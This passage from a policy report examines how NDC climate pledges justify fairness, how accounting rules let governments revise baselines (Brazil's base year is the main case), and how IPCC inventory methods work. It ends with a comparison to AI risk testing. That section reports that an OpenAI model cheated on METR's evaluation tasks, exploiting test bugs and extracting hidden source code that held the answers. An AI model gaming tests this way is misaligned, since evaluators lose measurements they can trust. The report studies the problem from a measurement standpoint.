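Pledges seem to have become fuller on most subjects at once, including some that Annex I does not list. References to children and youth rose by 27 percentage points and references to loss and damage by 26, though Annex I has no item on either. The rise on Article 6 was similar, at 25 points. The secretariat connects it with the completion of the Article 6 rules in November 2024, after which more governments began to define their approach. Economy-wide targets had a net gain of five Parties. The CMA encouraged such targets in 2023, which may explain the gain better than a duty to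 describe coverage does.

The test is limited to a handful of subjects that the secretariat chose to compare. It covers none of the technical items, where a compulsory list might have its largest effect. Youth organisations and vulnerable states press governments to mention their concerns, so these subjects can spread through pledges without a rule. Few people campaign for a ministry to publish the data source for its reference year or the growth rate behind its forecast, and officials may well leave these out unless required to include them.

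A better study would compare each government's last pledge under the encouraged list with its first under the compulsory one, item by item. It would also need to grade the entries, for example by whether a reader could calculate the target in tonnes from the pledge alone. By that standard, a single missing value, such as the size of China's peak, would matter more than several pages on planning. Even this study could not make a before-and-after comparison for the stocktake item, because the first stocktake ended only in 2023 and earlier pledges could not have responded to it.

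## The duty to explain why a pledge is fair and ambitious

Most of the Annex I headings require a government to describe its pledge, but heading 6 requires it to defend the pledge. The heading has five items in the UNFCCC's text. A Party must state how it considers its pledge fair and ambitious in the light of its national circumstances, and it must give its fairness considerations, "including reflecting on equity". It must also explain how it has addressed the treaty's rule on progression and highest possible ambition, which also requires a pledge to reflect the Party's "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". In the climate regime, that phrase means that all states share the problem, but those with higher emissions and more wealth should do more. The last two items concern the different kinds of pledge that the treaty expects from, or allows to, richer,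 poorer and especially vulnerable states.

At Lima in 2014, governments first invited one another to explain why their pledges were fair, but they have never defined "fair" or "ambitious". Will (2020), in *The Specification of Rules of Differentiation in the NDCs*, notes that the word "fair" occurs only in the decisions around the Paris Agreement and not in the treaty. Each Party must state its criteria but may define them as it likes. Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues (2021) observe in *National ‘fair shares’ in reducing greenhouse gas emissions* that the treaty also has no mechanism for reviewing whether an individual state's pledge is adequate.

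### The arguments in the first pledges

*Countries start to explain how their climate contributions are fair* (Winkler, Höhne and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed count of these explanations. It covers 163 pledges filed by 31 October 2016, counting the EU's joint pledge once, and sorts them by how well each government supported its claim. Seventy-five pledges had no detailed explanation, 86 had an analysis by the country's own experts, and only Nigeria's and South Africa's drew on work by experts elsewhere. Forty-seven governments named an indicator without giving its value, 29 gave a value, and 9 worked out what the indicator implied for their emissions.

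The researchers also counted the arguments themselves. Most governments used more than one.

| Argument | Pledges using it, of 163 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to climate change | 108 | How much the country should cut |
| A small share of world emissions | 101 | How many people produce that share |
| Low or falling emissions per head | 60 | Past emissions and ability to pay |
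| Being a least developed country or small island state | 55 | How much effort is still fair |
| Consistency with 1.5 or 2 °C | 27 | How the Party divides the global effort between countries |
| Historical responsibility | 21 | The year from which to count |

The most common argument about emission cuts is that a country produces only a small share of the world's emissions, and this is usually true. Of the 101 governments that used this argument, 96 had less than 1 per cent. But when Winkler and colleagues added up the shares of all 101 from a single data set for 2012, the total came to 23.5 per cent. (The governments' own figures, which used different years and gases, add up to 18.2 per cent.) If all these countries could fairly do little, almost a quarter of the world's emissions would face no serious cuts. Some governments also seem to have offered little support for the argument. Only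 88 pledges contained any analysis of fairness and the other 75 gave no detailed explanation, so at least 13 of the 101 governments made the argument without one.

Governments were more selective in citing emissions per head. The researchers found this argument in the pledges of 54 per cent of countries with per-head emissions below the world average, most of which cited their low level. Only 16 per cent of countries above the average used it, and two-thirds of those said their emissions per head were falling.

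In these pledges, governments mention cost mainly to claim that further cuts would be expensive because their economies are already efficient. Few mention their past emissions, and *A principle-based framework to determine countries’ fair warming contributions* likewise finds that countries seldom account for their full historical responsibility or their relative capability to make deep cuts. None of the 163 governments said what would happen if every other country applied the same standard.

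Rajamani and colleagues extended this work to 168 pledges filed by the end of 2020, of which 41 were revisions. They compared the arguments in the pledges with widely accepted principles of international environmental law, such as sustainable development and the special circumstances of vulnerable states. They found no support in those principles for arguments based on least-cost pathways or emissions per unit of GDP. They also found none for the small-share argument when it comes from a state that is neither a least developed country nor a small island. On this test, many governments relied on an argument with no legal basis in their case. The principles are open to interpretation, so a government could dispute this reading.

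### One country, two verdicts

An example shows how much depends on the choice of indicator. Suppose the world has 8 billion people, emits 50 billion tonnes a year and has agreed to cut this to 20 billion. Populations stay the same.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Emissions now | 200 million tonnes | 2,500 million tonnes |
| Share of world emissions | 0.4% | 5% |
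| Emissions per head | 20 tonnes | 2.5 tonnes |
| Limit if every country cuts by the same percentage | 80 million tonnes | 1,000 million tonnes |
| Limit if every person gets the same amount | 25 million tonnes | 2,500 million tonnes |

Country A can truthfully write that it causes 0.4 per cent of world emissions, and a promise to cut its emissions by 60 per cent would look generous. But its emissions per person are among the highest in the world, and the promised cut would still leave it emitting 80 million tonnes, more than three times its limit under an equal division per person. Country B's share of world emissions is 12 times A's, but its people already emit only what an equal division would allow.

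The small-share argument also depends on where borders lie. If Country B split into 100 states of 10 million people, each would have 0.05 per cent of world emissions and could make the argument more convincingly than A does, although nobody's emissions would have changed. Emissions per head would stay at 2.5 tonnes, but that measure leaves out wealth and past emissions, so it cannot show on its own whether a pledge is fair.

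### Real explanations, tested

Canada resembles Country A. According to *Tempering and enabling ambition* (Holz, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2023), Canada's first pledge had no separate fairness section, but in it Canada stated that it produced only 1.6 per cent of world emissions. Canada had about half a per cent of the world's population, so its emissions per head were roughly three times the average. Canada also noted that its emissions per head were declining, which is relevant to its effort but does not answer the objection that they were high.

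The EU appealed to an outside standard. It promised to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. It described this as consistent with its own objective of an 80 to 95 per cent cut by 2050, and with the "necessary reductions according to the IPCC", the UN's climate science panel, for developed countries as a group. Readers can check this claim, and it holds only in part. A 40 per cent cut over the 40 years to 2030 averages one percentage point a year, but reaching the 2050 range would then take 2 to 2.75 points a year. The EU did not explain in this passage why leaving the faster cuts until later was fair, or what its share of the group's effort should be.

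*Entry points for assessing 'fair shares' in national mitigation contributions* (Pelz et al., 2025) quotes more recent explanations without naming the countries. One government wrote that its pledge "exceeds a straight-line path" to net-zero emissions across its whole economy by 2050 at the latest. Pelz et al. object that the government chose this benchmark itself and referred to no other Party. The benchmark also favours high emitters. If two countries start at 20 and 5 tonnes per person and follow straight lines to zero, they will be at 10 and 2.5 tonnes halfway, so the first will still emit four times as much per person.

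A developing country cited its low past emissions and said its target was fair because it would bring "a significant deviation from a business-as-usual scenario emission". The first argument compares the country with other states, but the second compares it only with its own forecast.

South Africa came closer to giving reasons that others could examine. It set a range of 398 to 614 million tonnes for 2025 and 2030 and stated that even the upper end was more ambitious than the share of a 2 °C carbon budget that its experts had calculated to be fair. This claim is specific enough for another analyst to disprove. But Winkler and colleagues noted that South Africa did not report the values of its indicators, so a reader could not repeat the calculation from the pledge alone.

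Claims about ambition are harder to test. Outsiders can check progression by converting two successive pledges to tonnes, but "highest possible ambition" depends on what else the government could have done, which governments rarely publish. Kenya is an exception. It had identified a potential cut of 60 per cent below its baseline by 2030 and pledged 30 per cent, justifying the difference by its low historical responsibility, its development needs and its need for foreign support. Outsiders can therefore debate whether those reasons justify pledging only half of the potential cut.

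### Whether the reasons shape the pledge

To find out where such targets came from, Holz and colleagues interviewed 30 officials and close observers in Canada, the EU, Kenya and South Africa in 2018. In most cases the government had built the target on existing domestic policy, so the pledge text mostly explained a decision the government had already largely made. Fairness had still played a part earlier. In South Africa, for example, modellers had allowed for a "burden-sharing discount" because it is a developing country, and their work informed the emissions path that the government adopted in 2011 and used in its 2015 pledge.

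Canada's published reasons for its pledge differed from its actual ones. Interviewees said that officials had compared Canada's effort with that of the United States, the EU and China, and had worried about placing an unfair burden on the provinces. The researchers found neither consideration among the pledge's fairness and ambition arguments. Four countries are too few to generalise from, but the Canadian case shows that a government can make a serious comparison with its peers and publish a less thorough one.

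In a wider statistical comparison, *Fairness conceptions and self-determined mitigation ambition under the Paris Agreement*, Sælen (2019) found no clear relationship between the fairness principles that countries supported and the ambition of their pledges, and no evidence that countries strategically advocated the principle that would give them the largest emissions allowance. Winkler and colleagues also found countries that did not make full use of indicators that favoured them. Mali put a figure only on its small share, although it had the lowest emissions per head and the lowest income of the 12 countries they compared. Trinidad and Tobago did not mention its small share, which was its most favourable indicator.

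These findings only partly support the charge that the explanations are self-serving. High emitters tend to avoid the per-head measure, as the 16 per cent figure shows, but governments do not seem to calculate which argument would suit them best. In many cases, a weak statement may be due more to haste or a lack of analysts than to cunning.

### Does forced justification discipline governments?

The case for the duty is that a government that must give reasons can be challenged on them. Rajamani and Bodansky's comparison with judges rests on this idea. Rajamani and colleagues add that when a state invokes a principle in its pledge, it strengthens that principle and may help turn it into customary law. Other states and campaigners can then hold the government to a standard it has endorsed. The explanations may also matter in court, since judges in the Netherlands and Germany have already considered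 whether national climate targets represent a fair share. The International Court of Justice's 2025 finding that states' discretion over their pledges is limited gives litigants another reason to examine them.

Critics reply that a duty to give reasons is weak when the government giving them also chooses the standard. *Fairness(es) and the INDCs*, a post on the political philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, points out that Parties may adopt any number of conceptions of fairness, "with no guarantee that the resulting 'fair' shares will remain within the budget". Under an agreed carbon budget, a larger share for one country would visibly leave less for the others. When each government explains its pledge separately, all of them can be fair by their own accounts while total emissions exceed the budget. There is also a legal risk, because, as Will explains, a criterion that enough Parties use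 uniformly might come to influence how lawyers interpret the treaty. The small-share argument is already common enough to be a candidate, so boilerplate could in principle gain authority through repetition.

Critics of a weak explanation also have no agreed standard of fairness to judge it by. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (2025) finds that the choice of fairness principle substantially affects a country's modelled allowance in the short run, though it still identifies many countries with insufficient pledges. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) describes a review of 16 fair-share studies, ten of which claimed to be neutral but drew on a narrow set of ethical views. Averaging studies does not remove the problem. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* criticises Climate Action Tracker, an online tool that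 rates national targets, for combining studies whose assumptions may contradict one another. A government accused of choosing a convenient standard can therefore make the same accusation against its critics.

The evidence supports a limited case for the duty. Because governments put their reasons in writing, researchers have been able to make specific criticisms of them, but it is much less clear that this has made any government change its target. Critics can also judge pledges without the explanations. Climate Action Network, a global coalition of campaign groups, judged the latest pledges of developed countries in *NDCs 3.0* and failed them all, using three tests of its own on fossil fuel production, climate finance and a just transition for workers and communities. The Dutch courts likewise ruled on their government's target before heading 6 was compulsory for most pledges.

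Both large counts also stop too early to judge the compulsory duty. They cover pledges up to 2020, almost all of them first pledges, for which the Katowice list was only encouraged. The weak explanations therefore show what governments write when they have a choice. Coding the pledges filed since 2025 in the same way would show whether explanations have improved now that the list is compulsory. This would take little work, because Winkler and colleagues published their database so that others could repeat the exercise.

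Several proposals would tighten the duty without defining fairness. Winkler and colleagues suggest a list of indicators to choose from and three tiers of detail. At the first tier a government names an indicator, at the second it works out what the indicator implies for its own emissions, and at the third it states what the same principle would require of every country. Pelz et al. propose that a government state its principle, the quantity it is dividing, the formula, the data and what remains for everyone else. Will proposes a standard form. In its *Guidelines for NDCs 3.0* (2024), Climate Action Network asks governments to be quantitative where they can and to compare their efforts with their share of global capacity and responsibility.

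Requiring each country to state what its pledge leaves for others would probably do the most to expose a weak argument. Country A could still call its pledge fair because its share is small, but it would have to add that 250 countries like it would produce all the world's emissions. Parties could add this requirement to Annex I in the review that begins in 2027. Each government would still be free to choose its principle, but pledges would be easier to compare, which several developing countries have opposed in the talks on features.

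## Accounting rules that tie a pledge to its later progress reports

A government that sets its own target can meet it by cutting emissions or by changing how it measures them. Suppose a country forecasts that it will emit 500 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030 and pledges to stay 30 per cent below that, which allows 350 million. A few years later its economists raise the forecast to 550 million, so the same 30 per cent pledge now allows 385 million. If the country then emits 380 million, it has exceeded its original limit but can still report that it met its pledge.

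Other changes have a similar effect. The country could emit 370 million tonnes, leave out a sector that produces 25 million and report 345 million. If a pledge limits emissions per unit of GDP, revising GDP upward brings the target closer without any cut in emissions. Many such changes are honest. Statisticians revise GDP for reasons unrelated to climate policy, and emissions inventories become more accurate as data improve, so a rule against all revisions would force governments to keep using figures they knew were wrong.

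### The four parts of Annex II

The accounting guidance in Annex II of decision 4/CMA.1 allows honest revisions and is meant to make all revisions visible. Governments set out its four principles in 2015 and at Katowice added the detail, which fills little more than a page of the UNFCCC text.

Under the part on methods and metrics, Parties count emissions with methods that the IPCC has assessed and the CMA has adopted, and with agreed factors for converting other gases into carbon dioxide equivalent. If those methods do not fit a Party's pledge, the Party explains the method it uses instead.

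The consistency rules limit how a Party can revise its forecast. Parties report on a pledge using the same coverage, definitions, data sources, metrics, assumptions and methods as when they filed it. They also "strive to avoid overestimating or underestimating" the projections they use for accounting. A Party may make technical changes to a reference point or projection, but these should reflect either a change in its emissions inventory or an improvement in accuracy that keeps the method consistent. It must report any such change openly.

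Whether the country in the example may move from 500 to 550 million therefore depends on the cause. If its inventory team finds that factories emit more than previously thought, the new forecast follows from a change in the inventory. If its economists have only become more optimistic about growth, the government would have to argue that the new assumption is more accurate, although it is supposed to keep its assumptions consistent. That argument would be weak, but the guidance uses the word "should" here and does not require anyone to approve the change beforehand.

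Even a justified revision of the forecast can loosen the target. To keep its limit at 350 million tonnes on the new forecast, the country would have to raise its pledge from 30 to about 36 per cent. Annex II does not require the country to raise its pledge, but it does require it to disclose the new forecast, so other governments can work out that the limit has risen.

The two remaining parts concern coverage. A Party must keep counting what it has once included, so the country could not drop its 25-million-tonne sector. But a country that had never counted the sector could go on leaving it out if it explained why. This may give a government with poor forest data a reason to delay including its forests, because it could not later remove them.

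### From pledge to progress report

Parties apply these rules in their biennial transparency reports. *Guidance Document of NDC Reporting* (López, González and Diez, 2024) describes a sequence in which a Party first states its goals and methods in its pledge, then reports progress using the accounting approach it chose there. The results go into a structured summary, and the UNFCCC's transparency guidelines specify its contents. The table follows the country from the example, assuming it had forecast 460 million tonnes for 2026 on the way to 500 million in 2030.

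| Step | What the Party reports | The example country |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Indicator | The measure it has chosen for tracking its pledge | Total net emissions |
| 2. Reference value | The indicator's value at the starting point or in the forecast | 460 million tonnes for 2026 |
| 3. Latest value | The most recent figure for each reporting year | 437 million tonnes in 2026 |
| 4. Comparison | The latest value against the reference value | 5 per cent below the forecast |
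| 5. Final assessment | Whether it achieved the target, once it has data for the target year | Emissions in 2030 against the limit of 350 million |

The Party chooses the indicator, which must be relevant to its pledge but need not measure emissions. It could be the share of renewable energy or the hectares of forest replanted. If the Party recalculates its inventory, it must update the reference value "as appropriate". The Party also explains how its method in each reporting year is consistent with the one in its pledge, and any inconsistency with its latest inventory.

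The comparison in step 4 is undemanding. The example country is below its forecast, so it can show progress, but it must still cut 87 million tonnes in four years to reach its limit. These steps don't require it to publish a path to 350 million tonnes and compare its emissions with that path. The country also makes the final assessment itself. Because inventories may be two years old, the assessment for 2030 is not due until the end of 2032. A developing country that uses the flexibility to report data three years old could give it in 2034.

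When countries trade emission cuts, the seller and the buyer could also both count the same tonne. Suppose country A emits 90 million tonnes after selling 10 million tonnes of its cuts to country B, which emits 110 million. Under the rule against double counting, known as a corresponding adjustment, A adds the 10 million it sold to its emissions and B subtracts the 10 million it bought, so each reports 100 million. Their reported total is then 200 million, which is what they emitted. If only B adjusted, the total would be 190 million, 10 million less than they emitted. Parties enter the adjusted balance in the structured summary. They adopted the detailed guidance at Glasgow as decision 2/CMA.3, listed in UNFCCC's *Outcome of CMP 16 and CMA 3 on the related agenda items* (2022). The rule has had little use so far, since only two Parties reported transfers in the first transparency reports,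 according to UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025).

### Brazil's base year

In 2015 Brazil promised to cut its emissions by 37 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025, and gave 43 per cent by 2030 as an indicative figure. It also gave the resulting emissions in tonnes, 1.3 billion for 2025 and 1.2 billion for 2030. In December 2020, under President Bolsonaro, it filed an update that kept the percentages but left out the tonnes.

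Brazil's 2015 pledge put its 2005 emissions at 2.10 billion tonnes, but a later inventory put them at 2.84 billion, according to Política por Inteiro's *Brazil sets absolute emissions targets in revised NDC* (2023). In its updated pledge, *Brazil's Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC)*, the government followed the Annex I headings one by one. Where the list calls for the quantity in the reference year, it cited the later inventory without giving the number. It also said it might recalculate the figure as inventory methods improved.

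| Version of the pledge | Emissions in 2005 (billion tonnes) | Cut by 2030 | Allowed in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.10 | 43% | 1.20 |
| December 2020 | 2.84 | 43% | 1.62 |
| 2022 | 2.56 | 50% | 1.28 |
| November 2023 | 2.56 | 53.1% | 1.20 |

The 2020 update raised the 2030 limit by about 0.42 billion tonnes, or 35 per cent. The 2025 limit rose slightly more, from 1.32 to 1.79 billion tonnes. Centro Clima's *Evaluation of the Commitments of the new version of the 1st NDC*, from a Brazilian university centre, gives almost the same figures for 2025, and Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* puts the rise at over 400 million tonnes in both years. Rainforest Foundation Norway's *Brazil increases emission allowance in new climate plan* notes that many people at first thought the update confirmed the old targets. Brazil had emitted 1.57 billion tonnes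 in 2019, so the 2025 target, which had required a deep cut, now allowed an increase.

Observatório do Clima (2020), a network of Brazilian environmental groups, called the change a carbon "pedalada", a Brazilian term for creative accounting in public budgets, in the Portuguese version of its analysis, which Greenpeace published. Climate Action Tracker concluded that Brazil had broken the treaty's rule that each pledge must go beyond the last. The government argued that it had progressed because its 2030 target of 43 per cent was higher than its 2025 target of 37 per cent, but both figures had been in the 2015 pledge. A better argument was that the update turned the 2030 figure from an indication into a commitment.

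A new base-year figure does not always weaken a pledge. If better methods raise the estimate for every year by a tenth, the limit and the emissions measured against it both rise by a tenth, and the country must make the same proportional effort. Brazil's case was different, probably because the revision concerned land use and 2005 was a year of heavy deforestation. ISIpedia's *Short introduction on Brazil’s emissions* gives net emissions in the later inventory as 2.1 billion tonnes for 2000, 2.8 billion for 2005 and 1.4 billion for 2010. A correction that falls mostly on such a peak raises the limit but adds little to the emissions counted in the target year.

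Annex II would not have prevented this. It was optional for first pledges, including Brazil's. Even if it had been compulsory, the change would still have qualified, because it came from the inventory. Brazil would have had to report it openly but could have kept the higher limit. The only possible obstacle was the treaty's principle of progression, and it is debatable whether that applies to an update between rounds.

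Brazil corrected the pledge in two stages. In 2022 it raised the 2030 cut to 50 per cent and adopted a newer inventory, which put 2005 emissions at 2.56 billion tonnes. The Brazilian Report called this update "a dud", and UN Climate Summit's *What should Brazil do?* calculated that it still allowed 73 million tonnes more than the 2015 promise. In November 2023, after a change of government, Brazil returned to the original limits and stated them in tonnes, at 1.32 billion for 2025 and 1.20 billion for 2030. If the inventory changes again, only the percentage will need to be recalculated. Política por Inteiro and the Talanoa Institute, a Brazilian think tank, had recommended this since 2020. Public criticism kept attention on the issue, but the timing suggests that the election mattered more.

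Brazil has kept to this practice. Its 2035 pledge gives a range of 1.05 to 0.85 billion tonnes alongside the percentages, although the Talanoa Institute (2024) points out that only the weaker end will count for tracking progress. A country with a fixed limit also faces a risk if a better method later raises the emissions estimate for the target year itself, because it will have to cut further than it planned or miss its target only because the method changed.

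Whether Brazil's recent emissions fall within its 2025 target depends on how the base year is accounted for. In presenting its first transparency report, the Government of Brazil put net emissions in 2022 at 2.04 billion tonnes. They have since fallen to about 1.7 billion as deforestation in the Amazon declined, according to the DDP Initiative (2026). That is within the 1.79 billion tonnes that the 2020 update allowed for 2025 on the inventory it cited. On the newer inventory, the same 37 per cent cut allows 1.61 billion, which Brazil narrowly exceeds. It exceeds the fixed limit of 1.32 billion by about 0.4 billion tonnes. The comparison is rough because the inventories use different methods.

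### Indicators in the first transparency reports

In its 2025 synthesis, the secretariat examined progress towards the pledges of 79 Parties, counting the EU and its member states as one. These Parties produced about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020 and reported 248 indicators in total, most of them quantifiable. Sixty Parties used a single indicator, and the other 19 used between 2 and 37.

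Twenty of the 79 Parties left out the main table of the structured summary or submitted it blank, so the secretariat's staff had to search the text of their reports for the information. The staff could not assess progress at all for 11 Parties, because figures for the indicator or its starting point were missing or inconsistent. The results varied with the type of target.

| Type of target | Parties | Progress | Mixed results or more effort needed | Could not assess |
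|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below a forecast | 28 | 19 | 0 | 9 |
| Below a past year's emissions | 23 | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| All other types | 28 | 16 | 11 | 1 |

Every Party with a forecast-based target that the secretariat could assess had made progress, meaning that its emissions were below the forecast for that year (step 4 above). A forecast usually leaves out most climate policies, so a country can pass this test while its emissions rise. Countries with forecast-based targets, which are the easiest to loosen by revision, also accounted for nine of the 11 that the secretariat could not assess.

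In its assessment of progress, the secretariat did not count how many Parties had recalculated a base year or forecast since filing their pledges. Such revisions could affect many pledges, since 60 of the 79 Parties counted land use towards their pledges or had targets for it, and a revision in that sector changed Brazil's base-year figure. The secretariat could usefully add this count to later syntheses, drawing on the updates that Parties already have to report.

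These reports covered only 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic and the recovery from it distorted emissions, and they concerned first pledges. Most second pledges start in 2031, and Parties need not report that year's emissions until the end of 2034. Parties will decide on the accounting rules in 2028, so they will have to judge Annex II largely on the experience of those that chose to apply it early.

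## Agreed methods, from greenhouse gas inventories to AI risk assessment

Nobody can meter a whole country's greenhouse gas emissions, so government statisticians estimate them from records of fuel burned, cement made, animals kept and forest cleared. Other governments can make little use of these estimates unless everyone uses much the same methods. The transparency guidelines in UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) therefore cover methods as well as results. Each Party "shall use the 2006 IPCC Guidelines", an inventory manual from the UN's climate science panel, and any later version that the CMA agrees on.

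### Estimating the methane from a herd

For most sources, the estimate starts from one multiplication:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

The activity data measure the scale of an activity, such as the number of cattle in a country. The emission factor is the amount of gas each unit produces, such as the methane one animal gives off in a year. The IPCC manual offers three levels of method, called tiers, which differ mainly in where the factor comes from. The table applies the tiers to a herd of one million cattle, using invented factors.

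| Method | Source of the factor | Methane in a year | In carbon dioxide equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | A default value from the manual: 50 kg per animal | 50,000 tonnes | 1.40 million tonnes |
| Tier 2 | A national value, based on local breeds and feed: 65 kg | 65,000 tonnes | 1.82 million tonnes |
| Tier 3 | A detailed model of the herd by age, diet and season | 61,000 tonnes | 1.71 million tonnes |

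The tier 1 default is cheap because the government only has to count its cattle, but it misses some kinds of progress. If farmers switch to a feed that cuts methane by 10 per cent, the tier 2 estimate falls to 58,500 tonnes, but the tier 1 estimate stays at 50,000 because the number of animals has not changed. A government that wants credit for better feed therefore has a reason to pay for better data. When it moves to tier 2, it must recalculate earlier years, or the change of method would look like a 30 per cent jump in emissions.

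Parties have some choice among the tiers. They first identify their key categories, the largest sources that together make up 95 per cent of the national total, and "should make every effort" to use the tier that the IPCC recommends for each one. A Party that lacks the resources may use tier 1 if it documents why. A Party may also use a national method that better suits its circumstances, provided that the method is consistent with the IPCC's and the Party explains it. The rules therefore require a Party to choose from a family of methods and give reasons for its choice.

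Parties have no such choice over global warming potentials, the figures that convert other gases into carbon dioxide equivalent. They must all use the 100-year values from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report until the CMA agrees on newer ones. In that report, a tonne of methane is equivalent to 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years but 84 tonnes over 20 years, because methane warms strongly and breaks down quickly. With the 20-year value, the tier 1 estimate for the herd would be 4.2 million tonnes instead of 1.4 million. The choice between the two periods is a value judgement about how much near-term warming matters, so the Parties had to agree on one. A Party that prefers another metric may report it only in addition.

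### Why governments could accept compulsory methods

Almost every government belongs to the IPCC, founded in 1988. It issued its first inventory guidelines in the 1990s and revised them in 1996 and 2006, so governments had long experience with its methods before they made them compulsory for everyone. A UNFCCC (2013) decision bound developed countries first, requiring them to follow updated inventory guidelines, with 100-year warming potentials, from 2015. In 2018, a UNFCCC (2018) negotiating note still listed as open which IPCC guidelines Parties should use and whether developing countries should have a transition period. The first reports under the common rule were due at the end of 2024, 18 years after the 2006 guidelines came out.

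With the default factors, a ministry that has a livestock census but no research budget can still produce the required estimate. Governments also agree on what they are measuring, even though they dispute who should cut emissions. A tonne of methane is the same in Kenya as in Canada, and the amount emitted does not depend on how anyone estimates it, so estimates can be checked independently. For carbon dioxide from fuel, for example, Parties should compare their detailed estimate with a simpler one based on the national fuel supply, which the IPCC calls the "reference approach", and report the difference.

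A common method for greenhouse gas inventories allowed the UNFCCC secretariat to combine those in the first transparency reports. The Parties covered produced 69 per cent of global emissions in 2021, and their combined emissions had risen since 2005. The secretariat could not identify common trends in loss and damage. According to the UNFCCC synthesis, governments had no standardised methods for assessing the harm and no guidelines for reporting it, so their approaches and level of detail varied too much.

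### The uncertainty that remains

Agreed methods make estimates comparable, but not necessarily accurate, so parties must also estimate the uncertainty of their figures. When an estimate is the product of figures with independent errors, the simplest IPCC approach squares their percentage uncertainties, adds the squares and takes the square root. If a cattle census is accurate to within 5 per cent and the emission factor per animal to within 30 per cent, the emissions estimate is uncertain by √(5² + 30²), or about 30 per cent. A perfect census would barely reduce this uncertainty, but halving the error in the emission factor would reduce it to about 16 per cent.

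Land-use emissions are harder to estimate because forests both absorb and release carbon, and the inventory reports the difference. Suppose a country's forests absorb 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and release 450 million through logging, fire and decay, and each figure is uncertain by 20 per cent. The country would report a net absorption of 50 million tonnes, with an uncertainty of about 135 million, so its forests might be doing anything from absorbing 185 million tonnes to emitting 85 million. Revisions can also be large, as with Brazil's base-year figure.

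Governments' choices about land also affect the total. For example, a country can count the carbon in timber where the tree grew or where the wood is used. The guidelines allow either, but a Party that uses another method must also report the result under the "production approach", which follows wood from the country's own trees even after export. This gives readers a figure they can compare with other countries' figures, alongside the one the government prefers. The rule on wildfires is weaker because it does not require a second figure.

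### Who writes methods for testing AI

A frontier AI treaty could similarly require governments to assess the risks of the most capable models by an agreed method. No organisation currently sets such methods for AI, as the IPCC does for inventories. The nearest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in 2025 and updated in 2026. It reviews the research for governments but does not set binding measurement rules. Existing standards have a different purpose. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, but not how to score a test of whether a model can do something dangerous.

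Government institutes have started work on shared tests. A network founded in 2024 is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has published a best-practice document and held at least three joint testing exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one of the earlier exercises, in which members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

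The third exercise, in 2025, concerned agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. UK AISI said the aim was to "work towards building common best practices". This work is at a much earlier stage than the IPCC's 2006 manual and involves far fewer governments. China and the United States lead the field of AI, but China is not on the list of members, and the published list of participants in the third exercise does not name the United States.

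### One model with three results

A June 2026 test of one OpenAI model shows how far AI risk assessment is from having agreed methods. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent. An 11-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

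When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same basic software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
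|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest result is at least 24 times the lowest, from the same model on the same tasks. The results vary this much partly because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. The estimate depends on finding the task length at which the model starts to fail, so a few disputed runs on the longest tasks can change it substantially. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of these tasks.

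Under a treaty, the choice of scoring would affect how models rank as well as the scores themselves. METR had put an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol is less capable than that model if cheating counts as failure and far more capable if it counts as success. An error in a cattle emission factor can be large, but governments still agree on what they are trying to measure. With AI tests, they would first have to decide whether getting the right answer by a forbidden route shows ability. They might well decide that it does in a test of cyberattack skills, where breaking the rules is part of the skill.

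METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly placed the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The two conclusions are compatible, but they rest on expert judgement and on a threshold that OpenAI wrote itself.

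The measurements are uncertain even without cheating. Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". An hour of human work is also a less consistent unit than a tonne of gas. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in October 2026 succeeded 46 per cent of the time on the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would suggest an even chance of success on 11-hour tasks. Both figures may be right, because METR uses self-contained tasks with clear answers and times people who are new to them, while OpenAI's researchers do messier work that they already know. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's charts badly mislead readers about what AI can do in real research.

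### Three rules a treaty could write

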